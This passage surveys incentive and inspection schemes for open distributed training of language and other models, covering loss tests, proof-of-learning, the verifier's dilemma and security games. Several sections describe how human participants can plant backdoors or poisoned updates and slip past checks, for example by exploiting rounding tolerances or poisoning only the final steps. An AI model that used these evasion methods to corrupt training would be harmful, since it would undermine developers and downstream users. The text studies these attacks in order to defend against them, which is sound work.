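Loss tests have also decided real payments to participants. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that runs on the Bittensor blockchain and pays participants in tokens. The team used it to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, and anyone could join without approval.

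In each round, the server picks a few participants at random (five in this run) and measures how much a small step in the direction of each one's update lowers the loss. It measures this on data it had assigned to that participant and on other data chosen at random. An update trained on the assigned data should lower the loss more on that data, but one copied from another participant should show no such difference. The server scores the participant +1 if the loss fell more on the assigned data and −1 if it fell more on the random data, and keeps a running average, μ, of each participant's scores.

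The improvement varies a lot between rounds even for a participant who changes nothing, so the server uses the scores on random data only to rank the participants it has just tested. It then updates a long-term rating for each, much as online games rate their players. The server also runs fast checks on a larger group each round to see whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the participant's copy of the model is within about three steps of the server's. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row would cut it to 24% of its value.

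A participant's score is μ times their rating. Pay is proportional to the square of the gap between their score and the lowest score, so someone twice as far above the lowest score earns four times as much. This gives people a reason to put all their computers behind one strong participant instead of registering many weak ones. The updates of the 15 highest scorers go into the model with equal weight, after normalisation to stop anyone from dominating by sending very large values.

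Unlike the test by Commey and colleagues, Gauntlet accepts updates largely based on their senders' past scores. It runs five full tests per round and has at least 15 participants, so a uniform draw would test each participant in at most a third of rounds. A participant with a good record could therefore get an untested poisoned update accepted. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one bad contribution can get in before the server lowers the sender's score, and that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour entirely.

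*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run with the same system, in which at least 70 different participants helped train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. The server gave a negative score to anyone whose update improved the model more on random data than on their assigned data, and it rescaled updates relative to their median size. The result shows that an open network can train a large model that is competitive with older centralised ones. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text.

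Several parts of Gauntlet resemble a leader's commitment. Participants can read the scoring rule before they decide what to send, they cannot predict who will face a full test, and the scores the server posts to the blockchain determine their pay. But neither paper models what an attacker stands to gain, or solves for a testing rate or pay scale that would deter one. The penalties are lower pay and exclusion from the model.

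Neither run measured deterrence. In controlled simulations for the first run, Gauntlet correctly ranked a participant who trained on twice the usual amount of data and another who fell three steps behind, but neither was a poisoner. In the larger run, an average of 24.4 participants sent updates each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. The difference combines failed checks, suspected copying, weak updates and the effect of a 20-place cap, so it is not a count of attacks. The final model may have been good because the payments deterred attackers, because the filter stopped them, or because nobody seriously tried to attack. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) still lists as an open problem the design of incentive rules that resist manipulation and are efficient enough to enforce in real time.

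### Honest updates that look poisoned

Suppose several hospitals train a model together, and the server's held-out data comes from adult patients. A children's hospital trains honestly, but its update makes the model slightly worse on adults, so the loss test rejects it as it would a poisoned update. *RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) argues that performance-based tests cannot distinguish such participants from attackers, and that excluding them deprives the model of information it may need for unfamiliar cases. *FedGuard* (2025) likewise reports that defences based on trusted data become much less effective when participants' data differ strongly.

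A server that compares updates with each other can mistake honest participants for attackers when their data differ. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) tested several robust aggregation rules on handwritten digits with no attackers. When every participant had a similar mix of digits, Krum reached 97.95% accuracy and a median-based rule reached 97.72%. When the mixes differed, Krum fell to 89.90% and the median-based rule to 80.36%, while plain averaging stayed near 98.8%. The robust rules had been discarding honest participants who held the rarer digits.

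The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no server can bring the training error below a constant times δζ², however long training lasts. Here δ is the fraction of participants who are malicious, and ζ² measures how far honest participants' updates differ from their average. The limit exists because the server cannot tell whether a strange update comes from an attacker or from an honest participant with rare data. This worst case need not arise if the model is flexible enough to fit everyone's data at once, because honest updates then become more alike as training goes on, which makes attacks easier to detect.

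The paper's remedy is bucketing, in which the server averages updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. With groups of two, accuracy under the median rule rose from 80.36% to 95.59% when participants held differing data. Bucketing suits filtering better than punishment, though, because the server cannot tell which member caused a suspicious group average.

Because participants' data differ, there is no single false alarm rate a. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 340 and an inspection rate of 0.2, suppose that 95 of 100 participants have a false alarm rate of 1% and the other five, with unusual data, have a rate of 21%. The average is still 2%, and the 95 earn about 7.3 per update. The other five lose 6.7, more than the 6 that an attacker expects to lose, so the rule drives them out. A server should therefore estimate a separately for different kinds of honest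 participants before it sets a penalty. Even with an average like the 7.79 that Commey and colleagues report, a few people's updates could fail repeatedly.

Wrongly excluding a participant causes harm beyond lost pay. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to reputation, exclusion from future work and a loss of trust that discourages people from taking part. It asks developers to consider whether wrongful exclusion does more harm than missing an attacker.

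### Charging for exaggeration

Differences in data also give otherwise honest participants a reason to cheat. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy et al., 2024) studies participants who want the shared model to suit their own data. In one example, four participants train a model with a single parameter, x. The first wants x to be 0 and the third wants it to be 2. Training settles at x = 1.25 if all four are truthful, but at about 0.94 if the first participant triples every update it sends. The tripling lowers the first participant's loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises the third's from 3.69 to 5.39.

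Their remedy is to charge for large updates. If participant i sends the update mᵢ, then in each round they pay

k × (‖mᵢ‖² − the average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other participants)

where ‖m‖ is the length of the update and k is a constant that the server sets. Suppose k = 1 and three participants send updates of length 1. Nobody pays anything. If one of them triples their update, its squared length becomes 9, so they pay 8 and the other two receive 4 each. The payments always add up to zero, which means that the server has no financial reason to accuse anyone.

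Chakarov and colleagues prove that if everyone else is truthful, a participant's best response is nearly truthful, and complete truthfulness earns nearly as much. The proof assumes that each participant's loss function is smooth and strongly convex, roughly a bowl with one lowest point. It also assumes that changing the model by a small amount changes a participant's reward by at most L times that amount. The server needs to know L to set k, which is much like needing to know B. The proof covers participants who scale up their updates or add random noise.

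The loss functions of neural networks are not bowl-shaped, so the team also ran experiments on handwritten characters, the sentiment of tweets and text from Shakespeare. They divided the data among three participants, one of whom multiplied its updates by various factors up to three. Without payments, this exaggeration raised the participant's payoff, though only marginally on the tweets. With payments and a large enough k, it lowered the payoff on all three tasks. These results are more direct evidence about incentives than the accuracy figures from Commey and colleagues, because they compare what a participant earns from honesty and from exaggeration. However, they come from simulations in which the team chose the participants' strategies.

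Under this rule, a truthful participant with unusual data may have to pay because their updates are longer than other people's. The upper limit on that payment rises with the differences between participants and, if those differences stay fixed, falls in proportion to the number of participants. The charge depends only on an update's length, which is a more serious limitation for deterring poisoning. An attacker who reverses the sign of every number in an honest update pays no more than an honest participant, so the server would need another test to catch them.

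## Recomputing a random sample of the work

Another option is to check how the participant produced the update. The server, or an inspector working for it, repeats part of the training and compares the results. Repeating everything would take about as much computation as training the model without any help, so inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches and penalise the participant if any result differs.

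*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach for two purposes. The owner of a stolen model could use a log of its training to prove ownership, and anyone who hands training to untrusted workers could check that they did it correctly. Participants train as usual but log the examples in each batch and, at intervals, the model's parameters. An inspector with the log and the data can start from one saved set of parameters, repeat the steps that followed and compare the result with the next saved set.

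### Committing before the check

A participant who knew in advance which stretches the inspector would repeat could do only those. Zhao and colleagues, whose guarantee against skipped work came up earlier, prevent this by making the participant commit first:

1. The protocol divides training into stages and fixes a random seed, a number that determines the order of the examples and every other random choice.
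2. The participant trains, computes a cryptographic hash of the parameters after each stage, and posts the full list of hashes at the end.
3. Only then does the inspector announce which stages it will check, drawn at random.
4. For each of these stages, the participant sends the parameters from before and after it. The inspector confirms that they match the posted hashes.
5. The inspector repeats the stage from the first set of parameters and compares the result with the second.

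A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so a participant can't fill in a skipped stage after learning that the inspector picked it. Hashes also save bandwidth, because the participant sends the full parameters only for the chosen stages.

A participant can commit to a very long list with a single hash. *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang and Muhr, 2021) uses a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The participant posts only that last hash. To prove later that a value was on a list of 1,024, the participant supplies the value and the neighbouring hash at each of the ten levels below the top.

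### Why honest results differ

Two honest participants can get slightly different results from the same training. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 is 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics cards split long sums among many small processors, and different cards and software versions may combine the parts in a different order. *VerifiableFL* (2024) notes that repeating a whole training run may produce a different model for reasons like this.

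Inspectors therefore have to accept results that are merely close, and a cheat can exploit the leeway. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log backwards from a finished model would take at least as much work as training. They also suggested checking the largest updates, which they considered the most suspicious. Zhao and colleagues report that one group of researchers later forged logs that stayed within the tolerance and passed the check on large updates. They also report another group's argument that designing an efficient check with a proven guarantee against every attacker would first require solving hard open problems in the theory of deep learning.

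A poisoner can also exploit the tolerance. If it allows an error of size ε per stage, the poisoner can push the model by ε in the same direction at every stage, and every stage would still pass. Over 1,000 stages, the pushes could add up to as much as 1,000ε if ordinary training does not undo them.

Zhao and colleagues narrow the gap by fixing the random seed, which removes the deliberate randomness of training and leaves only rounding differences. They suggest computing at high precision and setting the tolerance low enough to rule out any meaningful attack. In their experiments with two image classifiers, none of the complete forgeries passed. The only cheats who sometimes passed had trained some stages honestly and skipped the rest. But the experiments ran on a single computer, so they give little indication of how low the tolerance could be in a network of different machines. Setting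 it too low raises the false alarm rate a, and setting it too high lowers the detection rate d.

### Private data

The inspector needs the data to repeat a stage. If the server supplied it, recomputation is a strong test even against poisoning, because a participant who swaps in poisoned examples gets a result that differs from the inspector's. But in federated learning, participants keep their data private.

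A participant can flip the labels in their own dataset and then follow the training instructions exactly. An inspector who repeats the work on that dataset gets the same update, so the participant passes. Recomputation shows that the participant did the prescribed work on some dataset, but not that the dataset was clean, so its detection rate for this attack is zero however many stages the inspector checks.

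Zhang and Muhr address both problems. Their inspector is a program that runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the participant's processor that the participant cannot tamper with, so the data never leaves the machine. The program picks which record to train on and repeats a few operations, such as two. It accepts only records with a valid digital signature, for example from authorised medical staff. Signatures stop participants from inventing or altering records. However, a signed record can still be wrong, and participants could choose which of their signed records to register.

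The protected part of the processor took only 0.36 milliseconds to check the forward calculation for one layer of a neural network. Most of the extra work is building the hash trees, which happens outside the protected part. This raised the participant's own time from 74 to 85 milliseconds for the forward calculation and from 112 to 173 milliseconds for the backward one.

*Nautilus* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) protects private data differently, in a system for training on vehicles. A vehicle that faces a spot check must supply a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Proving the training itself this way would take a great deal of computation. The proof therefore covers only the number of passes through the data, a hash of the compressed update, and the precision of the update's numbers, so a vehicle with poisoned data can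 still produce a valid proof.

### Deterring skipped work

*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) works out how large the penalty must be if inspectors check only a few stages. Its setting is a blockchain whose participants train models instead of solving the otherwise useless puzzles that secure Bitcoin. A participant receives pay R for a training task. If an inspector catches them skipping stages, they forfeit R and pay a penalty of γR. Inspectors check α stages, and checking a skipped stage exposes it with probability κ.

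Start with someone who skips everything, which Cao and colleagues assume costs nothing. They pass each check with probability 1 − κ and all of them with probability (1 − κ)^α. Their expected payoff is

(1 − κ)^α R − [1 − (1 − κ)^α] γR

which is zero or less if

γ ≥ (1 − κ)^α / [1 − (1 − κ)^α]

With κ = 1/2, the penalty must be at least 1/3 of the pay if inspectors check two stages, and 1/31 if they check five. At exactly those values, skipping everything has an expected payoff of zero, so the server should set the penalty slightly higher.

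A subtler cheat does a share ρ of the stages and skips the rest. A check lands on a skipped stage with probability 1 − ρ, so the chance of passing all α checks is at most

k = (1 − κ + κρ)^α

This cheat also finishes sooner. Someone who does half the stages can complete two tasks in the time an honest participant needs for one, so the fair comparison is pay per hour. Computing costs drop out, because both participants keep their machines busy all day. The same goes for the rewards they earn for maintaining the blockchain, except that a cheat may lose some of those too. What remains is the pay for tasks, and cheating earns no more than honest work if

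[k − (1 − k)γ] / ρ ≤ 1, or γ ≥ (k − ρ) / (1 − k)

Cao and colleagues prove that the right-hand side falls as ρ rises, provided inspectors check at least two stages. Someone who skips every stage is therefore the hardest to deter, and a penalty that deters them also deters anyone who skips fewer stages. For instance, with κ = 1/2 and two checks, deterring someone who skips half the stages takes a penalty of only 1/7 of the pay.

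If every check of a skipped stage exposes it (κ = 1), no penalty is needed beyond the lost pay. Someone who does half the work on each task finishes twice as many tasks but passes two checks only a quarter of the time.

Cao and colleagues also simulated 1,000 participants, using synthetic workloads as the stages rather than actual training. Cheats earned much less per stage with more checks or a penalty. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test how people would behave.

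The condition concerns skipped work and offers almost no protection against poisoning. If a task has 1,000 stages and pays 1,000, checking five stages with κ = 1/2 and a penalty of 5% of the pay is more than enough to deter skipping. But a poisoner can do 999 stages honestly and tamper with one. The chance of being caught is then 5/1,000 × 1/2, or 0.25%, and the loss if caught is 1,050, so tampering is profitable whenever the outside benefit B exceeds about 2.6.

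### Choosing pay and inspection together

Cao and colleagues take the pay as given. In *A Game Theory Reward Model for Federated Learning with Probabilistic Verification* (2025), Auricchio, Clough and colleagues let the server choose the pay together with the inspection rates, which can differ between participants. Their inspections use proof of training, which takes effort for the participant to produce and for the server to verify, so inspecting everyone in every round is impractical. They look for the pay and rates that minimise the server's total cost while keeping every participant willing to take part and better off training than free riding.

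A simplified example shows why the server should choose pay and the inspection rate together. Suppose the server pays R for an update and inspects it with probability q. Training costs a participant 2, inspections always detect fake updates, and the only punishment is lost pay. A participant who trains earns R − 2, while a free rider earns R with probability 1 − q and nothing otherwise. Training is at least as profitable if qR ≥ 2, so higher pay allows fewer inspections, which cost the server 8 each.

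| Pay | Inspection rate needed | Server's cost per update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 10 |
| 4 | 50% | 8 |
| 8 | 25% | 10 |

The cheapest option is to pay participants twice what training costs them and inspect half the updates. Paying the bare minimum costs more overall because it leaves participants with nothing to lose.

Auricchio and colleagues report that, in experiments on several datasets, their choice of pay and inspection rates minimised the cost of training without slowing it. Like SEDULity, their model is about participants who want to avoid work, not about poisoners.

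### One attack or many

Descriptions of random checks often quote the chance of catching someone who cheats all the time. Nautilus checks 5% of updates in each round. If every check succeeds, the chance of catching a vehicle that cheats in each of n rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

which reaches 99.4% after 100 rounds. The chance of catching a vehicle that cheats once is 5%.

Both figures are correct, but they apply to different kinds of cheating. A free rider gains only a little from each skipped round and has to skip many to gain much, so the 99.4% figure is a fair guide. A poisoner may need only one or two successful updates. With 5% checks, an attacker who needs two has a 90% chance of getting both through. Even a persistent poisoner gets an average of 19 updates accepted before an inspector catches one.

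Penalties should be based on the shortest attack that works. An attack that succeeds with a single update has a 5% chance of being caught, so with the illustrative values from earlier (B = 50, R = 10 and C = 2), deterring it requires a penalty above 1,100. A server that used 99.4% as the chance of catching the attack would calculate that it needed no penalty.

### Backdoors in outsourced training

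A short attack is less dangerous if later training erases it. Neural networks tend to forget what they are no longer trained on, so a backdoor fades as honest participants continue to train the model. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) combines this effect with random checks. In its setting, the model's owner assigns training steps one at a time, each to a single trainer picked at random. All trainers have the same access to the data, so recomputation can expose a poisoned batch.

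They model the contest as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Some states count how far the attackers have got in planting the backdoor, which takes a certain number of poisoned steps. The others count how many honest steps in a row have passed since the last poisoned one. After enough of them, the backdoor stops working. If honest trainers do a share h of the steps and the backdoor fades after n honest steps in a row, the expected time until it fades is

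(1 − hⁿ) / [(1 − h)hⁿ]

Suppose a backdoor fades after 11 honest steps in a row. Waiting for such a run takes 4,094 steps on average if attackers do half the steps, and about 22 if they do a tenth. One more poisoned step may then be enough to revive the backdoor. In the attackers' best case, honest steps never undo a partly planted backdoor, and the backdoor works 99.9% of the time if they do half the steps and 69% if they do a tenth. In their worst case, a single honest step wipes out a partly planted backdoor. If planting it takes five poisoned steps in a row, attackers who do a tenth of the steps have a working backdoor only 0.02% of the time.

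The owner checks a random 10% of steps and recognises a poisoned step, if checked, with probability 0.9, so each poisoned step has a probability s = 0.09 of being caught. Each catch reduces the trainer's weight in the random draw by 20%. Attackers who keep poisoning are therefore picked less and less often, and Seddik and colleagues prove that the attackers' chance of having a working backdoor tends to zero.

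The proof assumes that attackers poison whenever the owner picks them, regardless of the penalty, so the result is about removing attackers, not deterring them. It also assumes that training continues long enough for the catches to add up, and that attackers don't know when it will end. If they knew, they could work honestly until the last few steps and poison only those, leaving no time for the backdoor to fade. The owner can publish the inspection rate and the penalty, as a Stackelberg leader would, but must keep the end date secret.

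Seddik and colleagues tested the defence on an image classifier with 100 trainers, half of them malicious. The backdoor made the model misclassify pictures containing a small patch of pixels. After 10,000 steps, the backdoor worked on 99.52% of these pictures without checks and 7.20% with checks. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 80%, and the checks added less than 3% to the running time. The inspections were simulated, using a detection rate of 0.9 from earlier work, so the experiment did not test whether an inspector could recognise a well-disguised step.

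The drop is also surprisingly large. Under the paper's formula, each catch lowers only the weight of the trainer responsible. By a rough calculation with the stated settings, the 50 attackers would still be doing about a fifth of the steps at the end of the run. That should have been plenty to maintain the backdoor, which, according to the paper, takes two poisoned steps to plant and survives 27 honest ones. The simulation may have penalised all the attackers together after each catch, which would have excluded them much faster, but an owner could not do this without knowing which trainers were working together.

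### Models split across machines

Very large models may not fit on one participant's computer, so in pipeline parallelism each participant holds only a few of the model's layers. Participants pass intermediate results (activations) forward to whoever holds the next layers, and correction signals (gradients) back. A corrupted message affects everyone further along, and an honest participant who works from bad input can look like the culprit.

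Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) found in *SENTINEL* that some attacks ruin this kind of training within a few steps, before a random check is likely to find them. Duplicating all the work would catch them but use up half the computers. SENTINEL instead tests every message, which takes much less computation. Trusted machines between the groups of layers keep a running average of recent messages at each point and measure how far each new message departs from it in four ways, including the typical size of the difference and the share of numbers whose sign has flipped. The thresholds adjust during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

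A departure of at least 100 times the threshold leads to an immediate ban. Smaller departures add a point to the participant's record. Five points lead to a ban, and 100 clean steps in a row remove a point. When a machine flags a message, it notifies the machines further along so that they don't blame the participants who receive that message.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained language models of up to four billion parameters with as many as 176 participants. SENTINEL consistently achieved F1 scores above 90% across more than 75 attack set-ups. An F1 score combines the share of attackers that a test catches with the share of its accusations that are correct. It does not distinguish between missed attackers and false accusations, which matters when setting penalties. A test scores 90% if it catches every attacker but 18% of the people it accuses are innocent, and also if it accuses nobody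 innocent but misses 18% of attackers. The attacks SENTINEL missed tended to be weak and to do little harm.

That last result is reassuring about sabotage but less so about backdoors. SENTINEL's attackers wanted to disrupt training, so the harm showed up as a higher loss, while a backdoor can leave the loss almost unchanged. The method also needs a first phase with only honest participants, an honest majority at each group of layers, and honest participants at the first and last layers. Under the points system, an attacker can avoid a ban indefinitely by sending 100 clean messages after each mildly suspicious one, which would let them learn where the thresholds are.

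### The inspectors' own incentives

The analysis so far assumes that inspectors do their job. In open networks, inspectors are often other participants who are paid a fee for each inspection, and they might take the fee without doing the work. If the penalties deter all cheating, an inspection takes effort and finds nothing, so rational inspectors report that all is well without looking, which makes cheating safe again. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma.

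Zhao and colleagues formalize this as an impossibility result. If inspectors can report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and inspecting takes effort, then no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the participant is always honest and the inspectors always inspect. When the participant is always honest, every real inspection ends in "success", so an inspector does better by reporting "success" without inspecting, which earns the same payment for less effort.

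A bonus for catching cheats gives inspectors too little reason to inspect once deterrence makes cheating rare. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and a catch pays 100 more than a clean report. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than one update in 100 is bad. *SettleFL* (2026), a protocol for paying participants in federated learning, gives a cheat's forfeited deposit to those who expose the cheating. Participants can also avoid the cost of checking by staying passive, which is the better choice when there is no cheat to expose.

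A server that does its own inspections can avoid the dilemma by committing to an inspection rate, but if it hires inspectors, it has to give them a reason to inspect even when everyone is honest.

#### Planted deviations

One solution is to make sure inspectors always have something to find. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, the participant trains a secret random selection of stages, called flags, with one of two alternative seeds. The flags are valid training and do not harm the model. The participant commits to the list of flags by posting its hash. Inspectors must report which seed the participant used in each stage they check, and they earn a reward for every flag they identify correctly. The only reliable way to identify the seed is to repeat the stage.

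There are two kinds of flag because, with only one, an inspector whose first attempt failed to match could report a flag without further work. With two, an inspector who guesses is wrong half the time and loses more for a wrong report than a flag earns. If 20% of stages are flags, the reward must still exceed 11 times the cost of repeating one stage. At that level, the guarantee that inspectors work honestly holds as long as fewer than about 3% of participants cheat.

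Flags also let some cheating go undetected. A cheat can skip a stage and list it as a flag of the first kind. An inspector finds that the normal seed does not match, then tries one of the two flag seeds at random, which does not match either. Because cheating is rare, the inspector assumes the stage is the other kind of flag and reports it as such without testing the other seed. If the inspector tried the second seed, the report agrees with the cheat's list and the skipped stage passes. If the inspector tried the first, the report contradicts the list and exposes the skipped stage. The two outcomes are equally likely, which is why κ was 1/2 in the earlier examples.

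The scheme fails if participants tell inspectors where the flags are. Zhao and colleagues therefore have five inspectors check each stage and go by the majority, which means that at least three must be honest. Colluding inspectors who stay in the minority still help a cheat, because they always confirm the false list. With one of them, κ falls from 1/2 to 5/16, and with two it falls to 1/8. Putting these values into Cao and colleagues' condition gives the smallest penalty that deters skipping, as a percentage of the pay:

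| Colluding inspectors out of five | Two stages checked | Five stages checked | Ten stages checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 3% | 0.1% |
| One | 90% | 18% | 2% |
| Two | 327% | 105% | 36% |

A server that expects some collusion can compensate by running more checks, which is probably easier than collecting a penalty of three times the pay. If three of the five collude, they form a majority, and no number of checks will help.

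SEDULity is designed to make collusion difficult by assigning inspectors to participants with a hard-to-predict hash. An attacker trying to control a particular group would have to register many identities and lock up a deposit for each. When an inspector's report differs from the participant's list, other inspectors repeat the stage to decide whether to punish the inspector or the participant.

#### Comparing inspectors' reports

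An open network may have no trusted party to decide who is right when reports disagree. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proposes paying inspectors by comparing their reports with each other, which doesn't require anyone to know the true answer. Economists call this method peer prediction. The scheme still uses flags, because without them inspectors could always agree by reporting "normal" every time.

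For example, suppose that 80% of stages are normal and each of two kinds of flag makes up 10%. Two inspectors check the same stage. Each earns 10 if both report the same kind of flag and 1 if both report "normal", and each pays 5 if their reports differ. Suppose also that the other inspector is honest. An honest inspector then earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 on average, which is more than enough if repeating a stage costs about 1. An inspector who always reports "normal" without looking loses 0.2 on average, and one who always reports the same kind of flag loses 3.5.

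The condition "if the other inspector is honest" is essential, because two inspectors who agree always to report "normal" match every time and each earn 1 without checking anything. The guarantees in *It Takes Two* also assume that the other inspectors are honest. Under that assumption, an honest inspector at least covers their costs, a lazy one cannot expect to profit, and misreporting doesn't pay.

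The paper extends the guarantees to groups in which some inspectors lie or collude. A dishonest colleague can change an honest inspector's payoff by at most the difference between the largest reward and the largest penalty. If that difference is small compared with how much more an inspector earns by being honest than by any alternative, honesty remains the best choice even with a few liars in the group. Heavy fines for inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can therefore backfire, because an honest inspector among liars would have to pay them.

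## Choosing whom to inspect on a limited budget

A server that can inspect only a few participants per round has to choose which ones. Inspecting everyone at the same rate is simple, but an attack through some participants would do much more damage than an attack through others. Game theorists study this kind of problem with security games, which grew out of work on protecting airports, ports and other places that police cannot guard completely.

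### Targets and coverage

In the definition that Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) give in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, a defender has a limited number of guards and an attacker picks one target. The coverage of a target, c, is the probability that the defender guards it. The attacker receives Uᵘ from an uncovered target and a lower payoff, Uᶜ, from a covered one, so the expected payoff from attacking a target is

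(1 − c)Uᵘ + cUᶜ

For each target, the defender receives a higher payoff if the target is covered when attacked than if it is uncovered. The attacker knows the probability that each target is covered, but not where the guards are on the day, and attacks the target that gives it the highest expected payoff.

In distributed training, the targets are the participants. An attacker might bribe a participant or break into their computer, then send a poisoned update in their name. Inspecting a participant covers them for one round. Uᵘ is the gain from a poisoned update that nobody inspects, and Uᶜ is minus the penalty, assuming the attacker bears it. Some participants are more valuable targets, for example because their updates have more weight in the average. The standard game assumes the attacker always attacks something, so a model of deterrence has to add the option of not attacking, with a payoff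 of zero.

### An example with three participants

Suppose an attacker would gain 60 through participant A, 30 through B or 10 through C. The penalty is 40. The server can inspect one participant per round, and an inspection always detects a poisoned update.

If the server always inspects A, the attacker uses B and gains 30. Inspecting them in turn is worse, because the attacker can wait until the server inspects someone else and then gain 60 through A. The server therefore must choose at random. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) makes the same point about air marshals. The mere possibility of a marshal on any flight is a powerful deterrent, but it weakens if terrorists can predict which flights have none.

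By the same reasoning as for a single participant, an attack that would gain g is unprofitable if coverage exceeds g/(g + 40). That requires 0.60 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.20 for C. The total is 1.23, and the server has only one inspection, so it cannot deter every attack. It can still make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. Kiekintveld and colleagues' ORIGAMI algorithm does this by always adding coverage to whichever targets are currently most attractive:

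1. A is worth 60. Coverage of 0.30 reduces this to 30, level with B.
2. Raising A's coverage to 0.50 and B's to 0.286 reduces both to 10, level with C. This uses 0.786 of the inspection.
3. The server spreads the remaining 0.214 over all three so that they stay level. It runs out when each is worth 5.2.

The resulting coverage is 0.548 for A, 0.355 for B and 0.097 for C. The server cannot improve on this because all three targets are equally attractive to the attacker. If one were more attractive, the server could lower the attacker's best payoff by moving some coverage to that target. With coverage of one third each, an attack through A would be worth 26.7.

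A penalty of 80 changes the outcome:

| Participant | Gain | Coverage needed, penalty 40 | Coverage needed, penalty 80 | Attack payoff with equal coverage, penalty 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 13.3 |
| B | 30 | 0.43 | 0.27 | −6.7 |
| C | 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −20.0 |
| Total | | 1.23 | 0.81 | |

One inspection now deters every attack, with some coverage to spare, but only if the server divides that coverage well. Under equal coverage, A is still worth attacking unless the penalty exceeds 120. With the best division, a penalty of 58 is enough. A server that can't raise the penalty above 40 could instead carry out a second inspection in one round out of four.

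The higher penalty helps only if the server keeps using its whole budget. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which people inspected less when punishments were higher, though offenders also responded to the penalties more strongly than the equilibrium predicts.

The method scales well. With 100 participants and ten inspections, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose whom to inspect, but the server needs to calculate only 100 coverage probabilities. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that for any set of probabilities that fits the number of inspections, there is a random draw that produces it. With a single inspection, the server can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and inspect A if it is below 0.548, B if it is between 0.548 and 0.903, and C if it is higher.

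Attackers may not know the coverage probabilities, but Korzhyk and colleagues show that their ignorance often makes no difference to the defender's plan. If the defender can always leave out part of a guard's route, the best plan to announce is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker cannot see it. Air marshals don't meet this condition because they have to fly complete round trips, but a server that inspects participants one at a time does.

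### One attacker or several

With a penalty of 40, the best plan leaves the attacker indifferent between A, B and C, but the choice still matters for the server's losses. If the damage to the model equals the attacker's gain, the expected damage is 27.1 from an attack through A and only 9.0 from one through C. The server can steer the attacker towards C by moving a little coverage from C to A and B, but an attacker who slightly misjudges the payoffs might still choose A.

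The plan also assumes one attacker who makes one attack. If A, B and C are three people, each deciding whether to poison their own update, each expects a payoff of 5.2 from poisoning, so all three attack and the expected damage is about 55 per round. The server would do better not to try to deter B. It can deter A with coverage just above 0.60 and C with coverage just above 0.20, which leaves about 0.20 for B. Only B then attacks, and the expected damage falls to about 24 per round.

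A server that cannot deter everyone needs to know whether it faces one attacker with a choice of targets or several people acting independently. If it can deter everyone, the required coverage is the same in both cases. Korzhyk and colleagues found that their result about coverage the attacker cannot see fails in a relatively large number of games once the attacker can hit several targets at once. In training, two poisoned updates in the same round may also do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone.

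### Auditing a large population

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal facing a large population where each person decides separately whether to lie. Its examples are applicants for benefits and loans. The closest case in distributed training would be participants paid in proportion to how much data they report holding.

Each person belongs to one of m categories and claims to belong to one. Higher categories pay more. The principal announces a probability pₖ of auditing anyone who claims category k, and audits always expose a false claim. An honest person in category i receives pay(i). Someone who falsely claims category k expects

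pay(k) − pₖ × penalty(k)

If several equilibria are possible, Das and colleagues use the pessimistic convention, so people settle on the one that is worst for the principal.

A false claim to category k has the same expected payoff for everyone who makes it, so all liars choose the false claim with the highest payoff. People lie only when that payoff is higher than what they would get by telling the truth. A policy therefore requires choosing the lowest category that stays honest and the category that everyone below it will claim. For each pair of choices, only two sets of audit probabilities can be best. The main theorem is that searching these candidates gets as close as desired to the highest achievable payoff, in time proportional to m², where m is the number of categories. With ten categories, there are about a hundred candidates to compare.

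The search looks for a near-optimal policy because an exact optimum may not exist, as is usual under the pessimistic convention. In one example, half the population is in a low category that pays 1, half is in a high category that pays 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the high category is 4. Auditing just over a quarter of high claims keeps everyone honest and gives the principal almost 1.875, but auditing exactly a quarter gives the principal only 0.25.

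#### Safety in numbers

Another difficulty is that a fixed budget covers a smaller share of high claims when more people lie. Suppose the population in this example has 100 people. If everyone is honest, there are 50 high claims, and an average of 12.5 audits covers a quarter of them. If everyone claims the high category, the same audits cover only one claim in eight. Lying then has an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 1 for honesty, so people have a reason to keep lying.

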